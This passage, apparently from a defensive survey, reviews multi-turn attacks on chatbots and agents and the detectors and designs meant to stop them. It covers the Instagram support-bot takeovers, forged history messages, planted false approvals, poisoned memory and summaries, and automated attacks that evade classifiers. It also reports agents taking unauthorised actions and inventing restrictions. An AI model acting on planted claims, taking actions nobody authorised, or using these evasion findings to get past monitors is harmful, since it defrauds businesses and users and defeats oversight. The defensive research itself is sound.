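In spring 2026, attackers told Meta's support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses. The system sent a code or reset link to the new address, which let the attackers change the account's password. This was the largest recent incident involving a support chatbot, and it did not require a manipulated conversation. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. The attackers said the method failed on accounts with a second login step.

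Meta told regulators that the chatbot "worked properly and functioned as intended", according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. Meta blamed separate code that should have compared the new address with the one on file. Meta disabled the chatbot and removed the code that let it reset accounts. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the case hardly counts as prompt injection, since the attackers just asked the chatbot for what they wanted.

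The takeovers resemble the last step of the refund example, where the application acts on a customer's statement that it could have checked. They are not evidence that models become easier to manipulate as conversations get longer. A detector for suspicious conversations would have had only an ordinary request for account help to examine. Comparing the two addresses would have stopped the takeovers, however the attacker phrased the request or built up to it.

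The case is also unusual because there is an official number of victims. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, and give 17 April as the start of the breach and 31 May as the date of its discovery. Meta therefore took more than six weeks to discover an attack that took over whole accounts. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, before the breach began.

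The notice omits the number of failed attempts, so even this case gives no success rate. The plugin study counts vulnerable websites but not attacks by anyone except the researchers, and Microsoft's collection counts attempts but not their results. Estimating how often session hijacking happens would require the number of attempts and successes from the same set of conversations, and no published source has both for real attackers.

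Successful attacks that leave no obvious damage are the most likely to go unrecorded. The owner of a stolen account complains, but a refund paid on a false approval looks like any other refund, and a shop that noticed the loss would probably have no reason to publish it.

Companies can lose reports of flaws. Willing recounts that Pen Test Partners first wrote to Eurostar in June 2025 and heard nothing for weeks. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced its reporting system, and when the researchers reached someone through LinkedIn, Eurostar had no record of their message. Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost the same way.

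## Tests of detectors that read the whole conversation

A shop can't report a hijacked session it never notices, so catching these attacks requires searching the conversations. Detectors automate this search, but they differ in what they read, so good results for one design may not carry over to another.

### What a detector reads and what an alarm does

A detector can score each message alone, the whole conversation, or a sliding window. A window of three messages covers messages 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, and so on. A longer window is more likely to contain every part of an attack, but it also contains more harmless text.

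Some detectors read only the user's messages. They can act before the model replies, which matters when the reply could trigger a payment. However, they miss evidence in the model's replies, such as the chatbot's overview in the refund example.

Most detectors read text, so they can monitor any model. Others read signals inside the model, such as its hidden states. The model computes these signals anyway, so using them adds little computation, but the developer needs access to the model and has to calibrate the detector for it.

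An alarm can end the conversation, warn the user, hold back an action or trigger a closer look. A false alarm does less harm if it only triggers a closer look, so the first check can be more sensitive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, and sets two thresholds on its score. The probe decides the clear cases, and a model that is slower and more expensive to run decides those that score between the thresholds. The probe's training and test data include harmless multi-turn conversations that are easy to mistake for attacks.

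### A single-prompt detector in dialogue

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tested whether GradSafe, a detector built for single prompts, still works when an attack extends over several messages. GradSafe adds the word "Sure" after a prompt and computes a gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the probability of that agreeable answer. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine similarity between the new prompt's gradient and the average for known harmful prompts:

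score(x) = cos(g(x), g(harmful))

A score of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The calculation uses only the parameters that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The researchers slid windows of different sizes over the user's messages and scored each conversation by its highest-scoring window. They used 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 149 successful attacks by an automated version of Crescendo, the gradual jailbreak described earlier. They compared these with 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, matched in length to the human-written attacks. The table gives the probability that the detector ranks a random attack above a random WildChat conversation, where 0.5 is chance.

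| Text scored at once | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Two messages | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Three messages | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Seven messages | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All the user's messages | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, adding messages made the detector worse. Even at its best setting, it caught only 51% of the human-written attacks while flagging 10% of harmless conversations.

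The researchers attribute the decline to dilution, in which harmless messages pull the combined gradient away from the harmful direction. Results from the longest conversations, with at least seven user messages, fit this explanation: scoring one message at a time reached 0.86, while scoring everything at once reached 0.74. On Qwen, however, reading everything worked best, and no setting did much better than chance. The researchers also tried subtracting the influence of the surrounding conversation, which should help if harmless text only adds noise, but this lowered the three-message result on Llama from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72.

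The Crescendo results are worse than chance for every window longer than one message, so successful attacks tended to look safer to GradSafe than ordinary chats, even though nobody had designed them to evade it. The user's messages in these attacks were mostly neutral and formal, and the harmful content appeared in the model's replies, which the detector did not read.

The choice of harmless conversations also had a large effect. The three-message detector scored 0.98 against 183 conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about topics like cooking and travel. The threshold that flagged 8.7% of those conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones from WildChat. Part of this increase may come from length, since most of the artificial conversations had only two turns. The researchers also left some jailbreak templates in the WildChat sample, so a few of the alarms may have been correct. Even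 with these caveats, the detector flags too many real conversations to be usable at that threshold.

### Does reading more of the conversation help?

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* reports the opposite effect for a different detector, the paper's own JDPI method. When JDPI read all the user's messages so far instead of only the newest, the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flagged fell from 51.2% to 22.0%, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 6.3% to 4.2%. The percentages are consistent with a test on only 82 harmless conversations, with false alarms falling from 42 to 18. The improvement is large, but a 22% false alarm rate is still far too high for most products.

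In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang and colleagues compared several existing detectors, with each one's threshold set to stop 5% of harmless conversations. The table shows the share of attacks that still got through in three of their six test sets. In these sets, the model under attack was told to comply readily, so the results mostly reflect how well the detectors worked.

| Detector | Automated attacks on Gemini | Automated attacks on GPT | Human-written attacks |
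|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, newest turn only | 47.6% | 28.4% | 68.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, with history | 73.1% | 59.1% | 69.7% |
| WildGuard, newest turn only | 13.0% | 3.8% | 62.9% |
| Conf-Guard, best version | 12.5% | 3.4% | 47.2% |

Adding conversation history made Llama Guard 3 worse on five of the six sets. It had little effect on the human-written attacks, most of which the detector already missed. Conf-Guard combines an existing detector with a measure of how unusual the newest reply is, and this combination helped on all three sets in the table.

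A buyer who relied on the results for automated attacks would be far too confident. WildGuard missed about one in 26 of the automated attacks on GPT but nearly two in three of the human-written ones. The human-written set seems to contain only 89 attacks, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, but the gap between the two miss rates is much larger.

Conversation length can distort such results too, as with the CoSafe test set. *PsychoPass* (2026) tested detectors that track how the meaning or wording of a conversation changes from turn to turn. With length equalised, they scored between 0.65 and 0.70. About 30% of the conversations they flagged were successful attacks, compared with about 22% of all conversations, so a flag added little information.

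### A detector trained on long conversations

In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) built a detector that learns how messages relate to one another. Its first network processes each user or assistant message separately and summarizes it as a vector of 768 numbers. A second network compares these vectors, using attention to weigh how relevant each message is to the others, and can also use individual words. The detector then converts the combined result into a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

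The training data contained 98,626 conversations, 49% of them jailbreaks. About half of the jailbreaks used framing, such as presenting a harmful request as research or fiction. The harmless conversations included deliberately difficult examples, such as long conversations and polite follow-up questions.

On 14,038 test conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training for the task, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. Replacing the second network with a simple average of the summaries lowered detection to 75.6% and raised false alarms to 4.6%. An average gives every message equal weight, so a few suspicious ones have little influence. The drop in detection supports a version of the dilution account and suggests that a detector can avoid dilution by learning which messages to emphasise.

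Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that overlapped with the training data, including those with matching openings or endings. But the training and test sets both drew on WildChat and other shared sources, and both included artificial attacks of the same types. The detector may therefore do worse on unfamiliar attacks. The test also scored each conversation at its end, leaving out only the assistant's last reply, so the results do not show how early the detector would have flagged an attack. In a long attack, the model may already have given harmful answers before its last reply.

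The design's main advantage is that it requires less computation. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so 24 messages of 256 tokens each require 6,144², or about 37.7 million, comparisons per layer. Reading the messages separately requires 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and the second network adds relatively few. Doubling the number of messages doubles the comparisons needed to read them separately but quadruples those needed to read them together. Hu and colleagues argue from these calculations and do not report running times.

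The detector also limits computation by reading only the latest 24 messages (12 turns) and at most 256 tokens from each. Test conversations had up to 102 messages. In a conversation that long, a false claim near the beginning would be outside the detector's input, even if the chatbot was still relying on it.

### How many false alarms for each attack caught

Attacks made up 42% of Hu and colleagues' test set, far more than a shop would expect among its customers. If a share s of conversations are attacks, the detector catches a share D of them, and it flags a share F of harmless conversations, the number of harmless conversations flagged for each attack caught is

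F × (1 − s) / (D × s)

With D = 92.1% and F = 2.8%, the result depends almost entirely on how common attacks are:

| Share of conversations that are attacks | Harmless conversations flagged per attack caught |
|---|---|
| 42%, as in the test set | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 304 |

The last three shares are illustrations, since the true share for a given product is usually unknown. At one attack in 10,000 conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 would flag about 741 harmless conversations for every attack it caught, so the specialised detector is a clear improvement.

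At that rate, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 10,000 harmless conversations to raise only one false alarm per attack caught. The test set has 8,182 harmless conversations, too few to show whether a detector meets that standard.

### Anthropic's exchange classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for a detector built for a widely used product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous system used one classifier for the incoming message and another for the reply alone. Attackers could evade this system by scattering a request through harmless text, or by getting an answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question.

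The new exchange classifier reads the reply together with the conversation before it. It checks the text while the model is still writing, so it can stop a harmful reply partway through.

Paid testers tried to find attacks that worked on most of eight target questions. They found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the first exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but with so few weaknesses the drop could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four weaknesses on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The comparison also involved two different Claude models.

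The final version is a cascade in which a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or about one in 110 of those that reached the second stage. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

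A rate of 0.05% is far below Hu and colleagues' 2.8%, but the two aren't directly comparable because Anthropic's classifiers cover a much narrower subject and their rate is per query. Even at 0.05%, if one query in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught it, four of the five queries it flagged would be harmless. The main results don't separate attacks in one message from attacks over several, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from reading earlier turns.

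### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Anthropic's testers could learn from each blocked attempt, which makes their results more informative than results from a fixed set of attacks. But paid testers have limited time. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find attacks that worked across the questions on an earlier two-stage version. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later reported that an automated attack evaded the latest deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of attempts, using 25 harmful biology questions and three Claude models. If human testers find few attacks, that is therefore only weak evidence that a detector would stop an attacker who can automate the search.

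The academic tests are generally easier for the detector to pass. Hu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, and the gradient study excludes attackers who optimise against its score. Zhang and colleagues set Conf-Guard's threshold using some attack strategies and tested it on others. The detection rate they promised held in most cases but not all. This is a useful check on unfamiliar attacks, but an attacker who studies the detector could lower the detection rate much more.

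*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a more demanding set-up. An attacker model gets up to ten turns to pursue each harmful goal, and the defence checks the model's output throughout. When the defence blocks a reply, the attacker receives a refusal and can revise its approach. The attacker also receives a verdict from the classifier that scores the experiment, information a real attacker would not have.

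### Watching two internal signals together

Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest a detector that looks for two changes inside the model. The first is a steady fall in refusal-related activity over several turns. They warn against relying on this change alone, because refusal-related activity is also low in harmless technical discussions and creative writing.

The second signal is a growing connection between the role the user has given the model and the model's internal representation of its reply. In the researchers' experiments, this connection strengthened sharply at names introduced with the role. They propose raising an alarm only when both signals appear, which they say doesn't happen in harmless conversations.

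They offer this as an implication of their findings and give no detection or false alarm rates for it. None of the detector evaluations above includes the pair, so the idea remains untested. Creative writing is a difficulty because a user who asks the model to play a named detective through several chapters of a story might produce both signals. If the two usually occur together in harmless role-play, requiring both would remove few false alarms.

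The first signal would also be hard to measure reliably, because most of the fall described earlier was relative to a direct harmful request. A detector in a live conversation would never have that request for comparison.

### A false premise that sounds harmless

The refund conversation contains no request that a model should refuse. Hu and colleagues label a conversation a jailbreak only if the assistant produces harmful content, so a polite confirmation of an undeserved refund would probably count as safe. Training a detector on polite follow-ups as harmless examples could make it even less likely to flag the refund conversation.

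Detectors built for prompt injection have a similar weakness. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors on injected instructions, varying the wording of each instruction and whether it appeared alone or inside a document. The detectors responded mainly to harmful wording. They gave near-certain safe ratings to instructions that changed the model's behaviour without sounding dangerous, such as a demand to answer in code. When a model rewrote attacks in innocuous prose, the detectors missed nearly all of them.

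Those attacks still contained commands, unlike the customer's remark about the manager. The closest test with plain falsehoods is in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), which used passages that stated a wrong fact, such as the wrong number of episodes in a television series. Its detector flagged 14.3% of these attacks before training on prompt injections and 0.7% afterwards. Training it to recognise suspicious instructions had apparently made it less sensitive to everything else.

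Detectors built for a specific attack can do better when the false claims have something recognisable in common. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, tested detectors on replies influenced by invented statistics and studies. Two general detectors caught no more than 55% of these replies. A model with a policy written for this attack caught 80.5% and wrongly flagged 1.4% of normal replies. But many of the claims were stereotypes or medical and political falsehoods, which a model can recognise from its training, and that training doesn't cover a shop's approvals.

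*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that probes trained on as few as 125 documents scored above 0.95 at detecting documents meant to plant false memories. These documents were written to get something saved, which may leave a recognisable pattern. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a false entry reads like an ordinary company policy and nothing in the text shows that it is false. The paper recommends checking what the agent is authorised to store. *MemPoison* (2026) adds that several saved notes can each look plausible and cause harm only in combination, so checking them one at a time can also fail.

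None of these tests used a private claim like the manager's approval, but a detector that reads only the conversation couldn't tell whether such a claim is true, because an honest customer could leave exactly the same record. Reading hidden states doesn't help, since the model computes them from that text. At most, a detector could flag that a refund depends on an approval only the customer has mentioned, and it would flag the honest customer too.

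## Tests of designs that protect or limit the stored conversation

A developer can protect a conversation by controlling what enters the stored record or what the application may do based on it, without having to recognise attacks. Some of these designs give firm guarantees, but mostly about where a text came from, and a statement from the expected source can still be false.

### An unaltered record

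The most basic guarantee is that the model receives the same history that the application wrote. The simplest way to ensure this is to keep the history on the server, as Kaya and colleagues recommend for chatbot plugins. Alternatively, they suggest that the server sign each genuine message with a secret key, so that a customer without the key cannot validly sign a forged message.

If the server signs each message separately, a customer could delete a refusal and every remaining signature would still be valid. A signature over the whole history prevents this. It should also cover the session's identifier and the turn number, and the server has to remember which turn came last. Otherwise the customer could send back a genuine but older history from before the chatbot refused.

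Giovanny and colleagues tested a check on the whole history that uses a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a text. Changing even one character changes the value, and finding a second text with the same value is practically impossible. The check has four steps:

1. After each turn, the application computes the hash of the history and stores it.
2. Before the next turn, it computes the hash again from the history it is about to send.
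3. If the two values match, it sends the history to the model.
4. If they differ, it discards the history and restores the last clean copy.

The test ran Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite ten times on each combination of two facts and three of the five ways of presenting a falsehood. The check caught all 20 sessions in which the experimenters had rewritten an earlier reply, and Gemini adopted the falsehood in none of them. The other 40 sessions, which had the false claim in the current message, all passed the check, and Gemini adopted the falsehood every time.

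Perfect detection was expected because the same program rewrote the history and then compared the hashes, and a hash comparison detects any change. Giovanny and colleagues therefore call the result a demonstration of the mechanism. The lack of adoptions is also weak evidence, because Gemini had adopted these two rewritten replies in less than 1% of cases without the check.

The 40 sessions that passed are also hard to interpret. According to the paper, the experiment replaces the model's fourth reply under every presentation, and in these sessions the replacement restates the true fact. A hash changes whenever the wording does, even if the new wording is true, so the hash check should have flagged these sessions. Either the program took its reference hash after the replacement, or it did not replace the reply in this test. In both cases, the result is weak evidence about false alarms in a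 real product, where users edit messages and applications shorten long histories.

A plain hash gives no protection against an intruder who can also overwrite the stored hash, since the intruder can compute a new one. Giovanny and colleagues say the hash must use a secret key and be stored where the intruder cannot access it. Step 4 also needs a clean copy of the history, and an application that has one could send that copy every time. The check is therefore most useful when the history has to pass through something the developer does not control, such as a browser.

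### Keeping outside text out of the main conversation

An authentic history can still contain a stranger's text if the application retrieved it. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing an agent's memory into levels. A main agent holds the conversation with the user and decides what to do. When it calls a tool, a temporary worker agent reads the result in a separate context, without seeing the user's request or the conversation. The worker returns only a short structured answer to the main agent.

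The main agent has to list the fields it needs before the worker reads anything. To find the price of the coffee grinder, for example, it would ask for a number called "price", and the reviews on the same page would never enter the conversation. The list guides the worker, but the main agent accepts any answer in valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, even if the fields don't match. Wen and colleagues nevertheless call the returned values schema-validated.

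Workers can call further tools, which start workers of their own. Before a worker takes an action with outside effects, such as sending a message, a separate validator model compares the action with the user's request. The validator receives the list of tool calls but not the text the tools returned. If it rejects the action, a sanitiser deletes anything in the tool result that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed limit.

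The table gives results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. CaMeL is an earlier design with a stricter separation.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed without an attack | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66% | 63.54% | 48.27% |
| AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% | 52.87% |
| AgentSys with separate contexts only | 2.19% | 56.10% | 52.61% |
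| AgentSys without separate contexts | 8.62% | 62.49% | 50.19% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 29.97% | 33.39% |

Separating the contexts provided most of the protection, and the validator and sanitiser mainly recovered tasks that the separation had disrupted. Wen and colleagues describe the 0.82-point gain in usefulness as a slight improvement, but it is equivalent to less than one of the benchmark's 97 user tasks. The main drawback of AgentSys is the extra computation, since it used 3.25 million tokens, about four times as many as the undefended agent.

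Keeping planted text out of the record matters because text that arrives early stays in the context for every later decision. In tasks with four tool calls, planted text succeeded against the undefended agent 60.53% of the time if it arrived with the first result, 15.38% with the second, 5.88% with the third and never with the fourth. Different tasks contribute to each figure, so the position of the text may not explain the whole difference. No attack succeeded against AgentSys in tasks with four or more calls.

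When attackers knew the design and had another model repeatedly refine the planted text, the overall attack success rate rose to 2.06%. It reached 6.94% in the banking tasks, which most resemble a refund. Wen and colleagues identify text fields as the remaining gap, because a field meant for a name can also hold an instruction.

The gap is wider for injected assumptions. A field called "approved" can contain a correctly formatted "true" when nobody has approved anything, and the sanitiser removes instructions, not false statements. All the attacks in these tests planted instructions, so the success rate for planting false facts is unknown.

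Kaya and colleagues built two cheaper defences for website chatbots. One, UGCBuster, finds the parts of a page that visitors wrote. It groups the text by its position in the page's code, then uses a language model to look for signs such as usernames, dates and ratings. On ten shops, with three pages from each, it found the right sections and wrongly flagged one other section, at about $0.05 per page. A developer can then exclude the flagged sections, review them, or mark them as untrusted. Kaya and colleagues did not measure how many attacks this would stop. Excluding reviews would leave the chatbot unable to answer questions about what other customers thought.

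Their other defence uses a language model to add warnings to a tool's instructions, such as a rule that the chatbot may post only to channels the developer has chosen. The warnings cut attack success by 40% to 75%. If that is a relative reduction, forged assistant messages that had caused tool misuse 62% of the time would still do so 16% to 37% of the time. A developer could enforce the same rule more reliably by hard-coding the channel in the tool, where the model cannot change it.

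### Training models to rank their instructions

The instruction hierarchy protects the developer's rules even when hostile text is already in the conversation. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, define it precisely. The order is system, developer, user, tool, where "system" means OpenAI's own rules and "developer" means those of the company that built the application. Let B(0) be the set of all possible replies, and let C(i) be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i. Going down the order:

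B(i) = B(i − 1) ∩ C(i), if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise B(i) = B(i − 1)

Each role can further narrow the set of acceptable replies, but the model ignores an instruction that would leave none. If the developer allows only English and the user asks for French, the model answers in English.

The refund conversation contains no conflict for this rule to resolve, because the customer's claim doesn't contradict any instruction. The formula assumes that someone has already determined whether the condition in the shop's rule is true.

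Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicting instructions while an attacker model kept rewriting the lower-ranking one. The average share of attacks resisted rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so almost 12% of attempts still worked. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) discusses side effects under the heading "No capability regressions", although the model's win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

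Each training task is essentially one higher-ranking message followed by one that conflicts with it. *When Instructions Change* (2026) counts only a handful of works that consider both the hierarchy and multiple turns. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) leaves long conversations to future work because a longer test also changes the task's difficulty and the amount of text, which makes a lower score hard to explain.

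In one of the few direct tests, *IHDec*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured how often small open models followed the system prompt when the user contradicted it.

| Model and method | One turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 15.1% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with role markers (ISE) | 26.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IHDec | 52.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, no defence | 27.7% | 25.8% |
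| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason about the ranking (VerIH) | 47.6% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, IHDec | 43.8% | 41.9% |

IHDec requires no training. It removes each role's text in turn to measure how much the probabilities of the next word change, and adjusts them if a lower-priority role has more influence than a higher-priority one. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that trained defences fail over several turns holds for ISE but not for VerIH, which beat IHDec by about ten points on the same model. The single-turn and multi-turn tests may also differ in difficulty, since untrained Llama did twice as well on the multi-turn test. In some of the multi-turn conversations, the user contradicted the system prompt only in an earlier turn.

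Even with the best of these methods, the models followed the system prompt only about half the time. These models are small, so current commercial models may do much better, but OpenAI's results for a single conflict do not show that.

The hierarchy also depends on correct role labels. Kaya and colleagues point out that an attacker who changes one label from user to system gives the text higher authority, a situation the training did not cover. A developer who relies on the hierarchy therefore needs to protect the stored conversation too.

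### Checking the facts before acting

The shop can stop the false refund by having its payment program, rather than the chatbot, check the shop's own records and pay only if they contain a matching approval. The customer's claim then has no effect on the payment, even if the chatbot treats it as true.

Telling a model which actions are permitted is a weaker protection than having its tools enforce those permissions. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested small open models on office and programming tasks, with a separate ledger of permitted actions. When a model's notes contained a planted false approval, adding the true permissions to the notes only partly prevented unauthorised actions. The ledger was used to score the actions, but if the tools had consulted it, they would have blocked every unauthorised one.

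The lookup has to match the particular payment, so that an approval for one order can't release money for another. The customer's identity should come from the login, since anyone can type a name. The lookup also has to happen just before the action. On Chu's held-out tasks, 18 of 42 false authorisations in the models' notes followed an approval that someone had since withdrawn, and 21 followed a remark by a person with no authority to approve anything.

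The next table applies all four designs to the refund and two variants of it. The entries are deductions from how the designs work, not test results.

| Design | The customer types the false approval | The customer forges an earlier chatbot message confirming it | A stranger's review says the shop approves all refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| History integrity check | Refund paid | **Stopped** | Refund paid |
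| Separate contexts for tool results | Refund paid | Refund paid | Stopped, unless the claim fits a field the agent asked for |
| Instruction hierarchy | Refund paid | Refund paid | May be paid, as the review contains no instruction to reject |
| Lookup before payment | **Stopped** | **Stopped** | **Stopped** |

The lookup works in all three cases because it does not use the conversation as evidence. For the same reason, it can check only facts the shop has recorded. No database can confirm that the grinder arrived broken, and an honest customer whose refund was approved by a manager over the phone would have to wait until someone entered the approval. The check must also run every time. In the Instagram case, Meta had code that should have compared email addresses, but the code failed and the attackers got in.

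Looking up the approval before payment keeps the shop from paying an unapproved refund, but the chatbot may still tell the customer that the refund is approved. This could mislead an honest customer or lead to a dispute over the promised refund. To prevent that, the application would also need to check the approval before the chatbot confirms it.

### Session limits, reminders and summaries

Developers often consider ending a conversation after a fixed number of turns. Support for this is indirect and comes from the replay experiments, where shortening the history reduced compliance. A limit of ten turns would not stop an attack that obtains a refund in four, or prevent the model from adopting a falsehood as soon as it appears.

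More direct tests of reminders have had mixed results. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, repeating the user's request after each tool result cut attack success from 30.66% to 14.69% and barely affected ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues tested a system prompt written to help the model follow the ranking. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.7% to 48.9% with one turn but only from 25.8% to 27.5% over several turns, and it lowered Llama's multi-turn score from 31.2% to 13.3%. Repeating the ninety-day rule would do little for the shop, because its chatbot already follows that rule.

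Summaries can lose details as well as who made a claim, and the model no longer has the original turns to check them against. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) notes that exact values and exceptions to rules disappear first, and *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines how summaries drop the side conditions that users set. Approvals often contain such details. In Chu's development tasks, eight of the nine confirmed false authorisations either extended permission for deleting one record to other records or described a pending request as approved.

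Those tasks had no attacker, and such errors were rare. On new tasks, two AI readers confirmed false authorisations in 1 of 1,044 summaries by Qwen3-8B and 14 of 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b. They read only summaries that a simple program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested the summarising components of nine open-source programming agents. Five first turn the conversation into plain text, so an attacker's document can imitate a user's message. In 87% to 100% of runs with these five, the summary recorded a false approval from a document as the user's own. This never happened with the other four, which keep each message's role in a separate field. When Dabirsiaghi summarised the summary repeatedly, a false claim in the first version was still in the fifth.

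A history integrity check does not help at this point. The application wrote the summary itself, so its hash is valid and protects the false sentence along with the rest.

Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that compares every statement a summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages. It caught 77% of the false attributions, while telling the summarising model to ignore planted instructions stopped only 13% to 25%. The check wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content. Its simplest version, which required exact quotations, relabelled at least 72% because good summaries paraphrase.

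In the refund case, this check would find that the customer did mention an approval. At best, the summary would still read "the customer says that a manager approved". The results suggest it would be safer to keep approvals out of summaries and load them from the shop's records each time, but none of the studies here tested that design.

Restarting the session removes a planted claim only if nothing carries it over. Each new run in Chu's experiment was in effect a restart, since the model received only the system prompt and the old summary. When the summary contained a false authorisation, the model took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs. Saved memory can also carry a claim into a new session, as the fraud operator's stored note did.

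### Restoring a session after finding a planted claim

The first step is to suspend payments and other actions in that session and save a copy of the record for investigation. Someone then has to trace the claim, because deleting the original statement may not remove it. In the refund conversation, deleting the customer's remark at turn 2 would leave the chatbot's overview at turn 3, which states the approval more confidently. Copies may also be in summaries, in saved memory, or in a review that the application will retrieve again later.

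Removing the false claim seems to work better than correcting it. When Chu replaced a planted false approval with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 53 to 1 of 142 runs. A correction leaves the claim in the context, where the model can return to it, as it usually did after recovering in the false-premise experiment. Telling the model to forget the claim is no more reliable. *When Instructions Change* cites work in which testers elicited content the model had been told to forget every time they tried.

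Removal was less effective for errors the models had made themselves. Replacing these errors with neutral text cut the 24 unauthorised actions to 7, but in a later set of runs it cut them only from 17 to 11 of 48. Models also invented restrictions, such as an approval that no rule required. On new tasks, removing the invented restrictions barely changed how often the model asked for confirmation, from 126 to 119 of 148 runs, perhaps because other parts of the summary still implied them. Replacing them with the true permission stopped most of the requests. The best-supported repair is therefore to replace the false sentence with the correct record.

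If the application has kept the original messages, it can rebuild the conversation from the last turn before the claim, which also discards any summary written since. Otherwise it has to edit the summary or start again from its own records. A tester should then ask several different follow-up questions to check whether the claim still affects the answers.

None of this reverses what the application has already done. The shop's restored record would show that the customer claimed an approval and that the shop has none on file. Someone would still have to search the payment log for the refund and any others issued because of the same claim.
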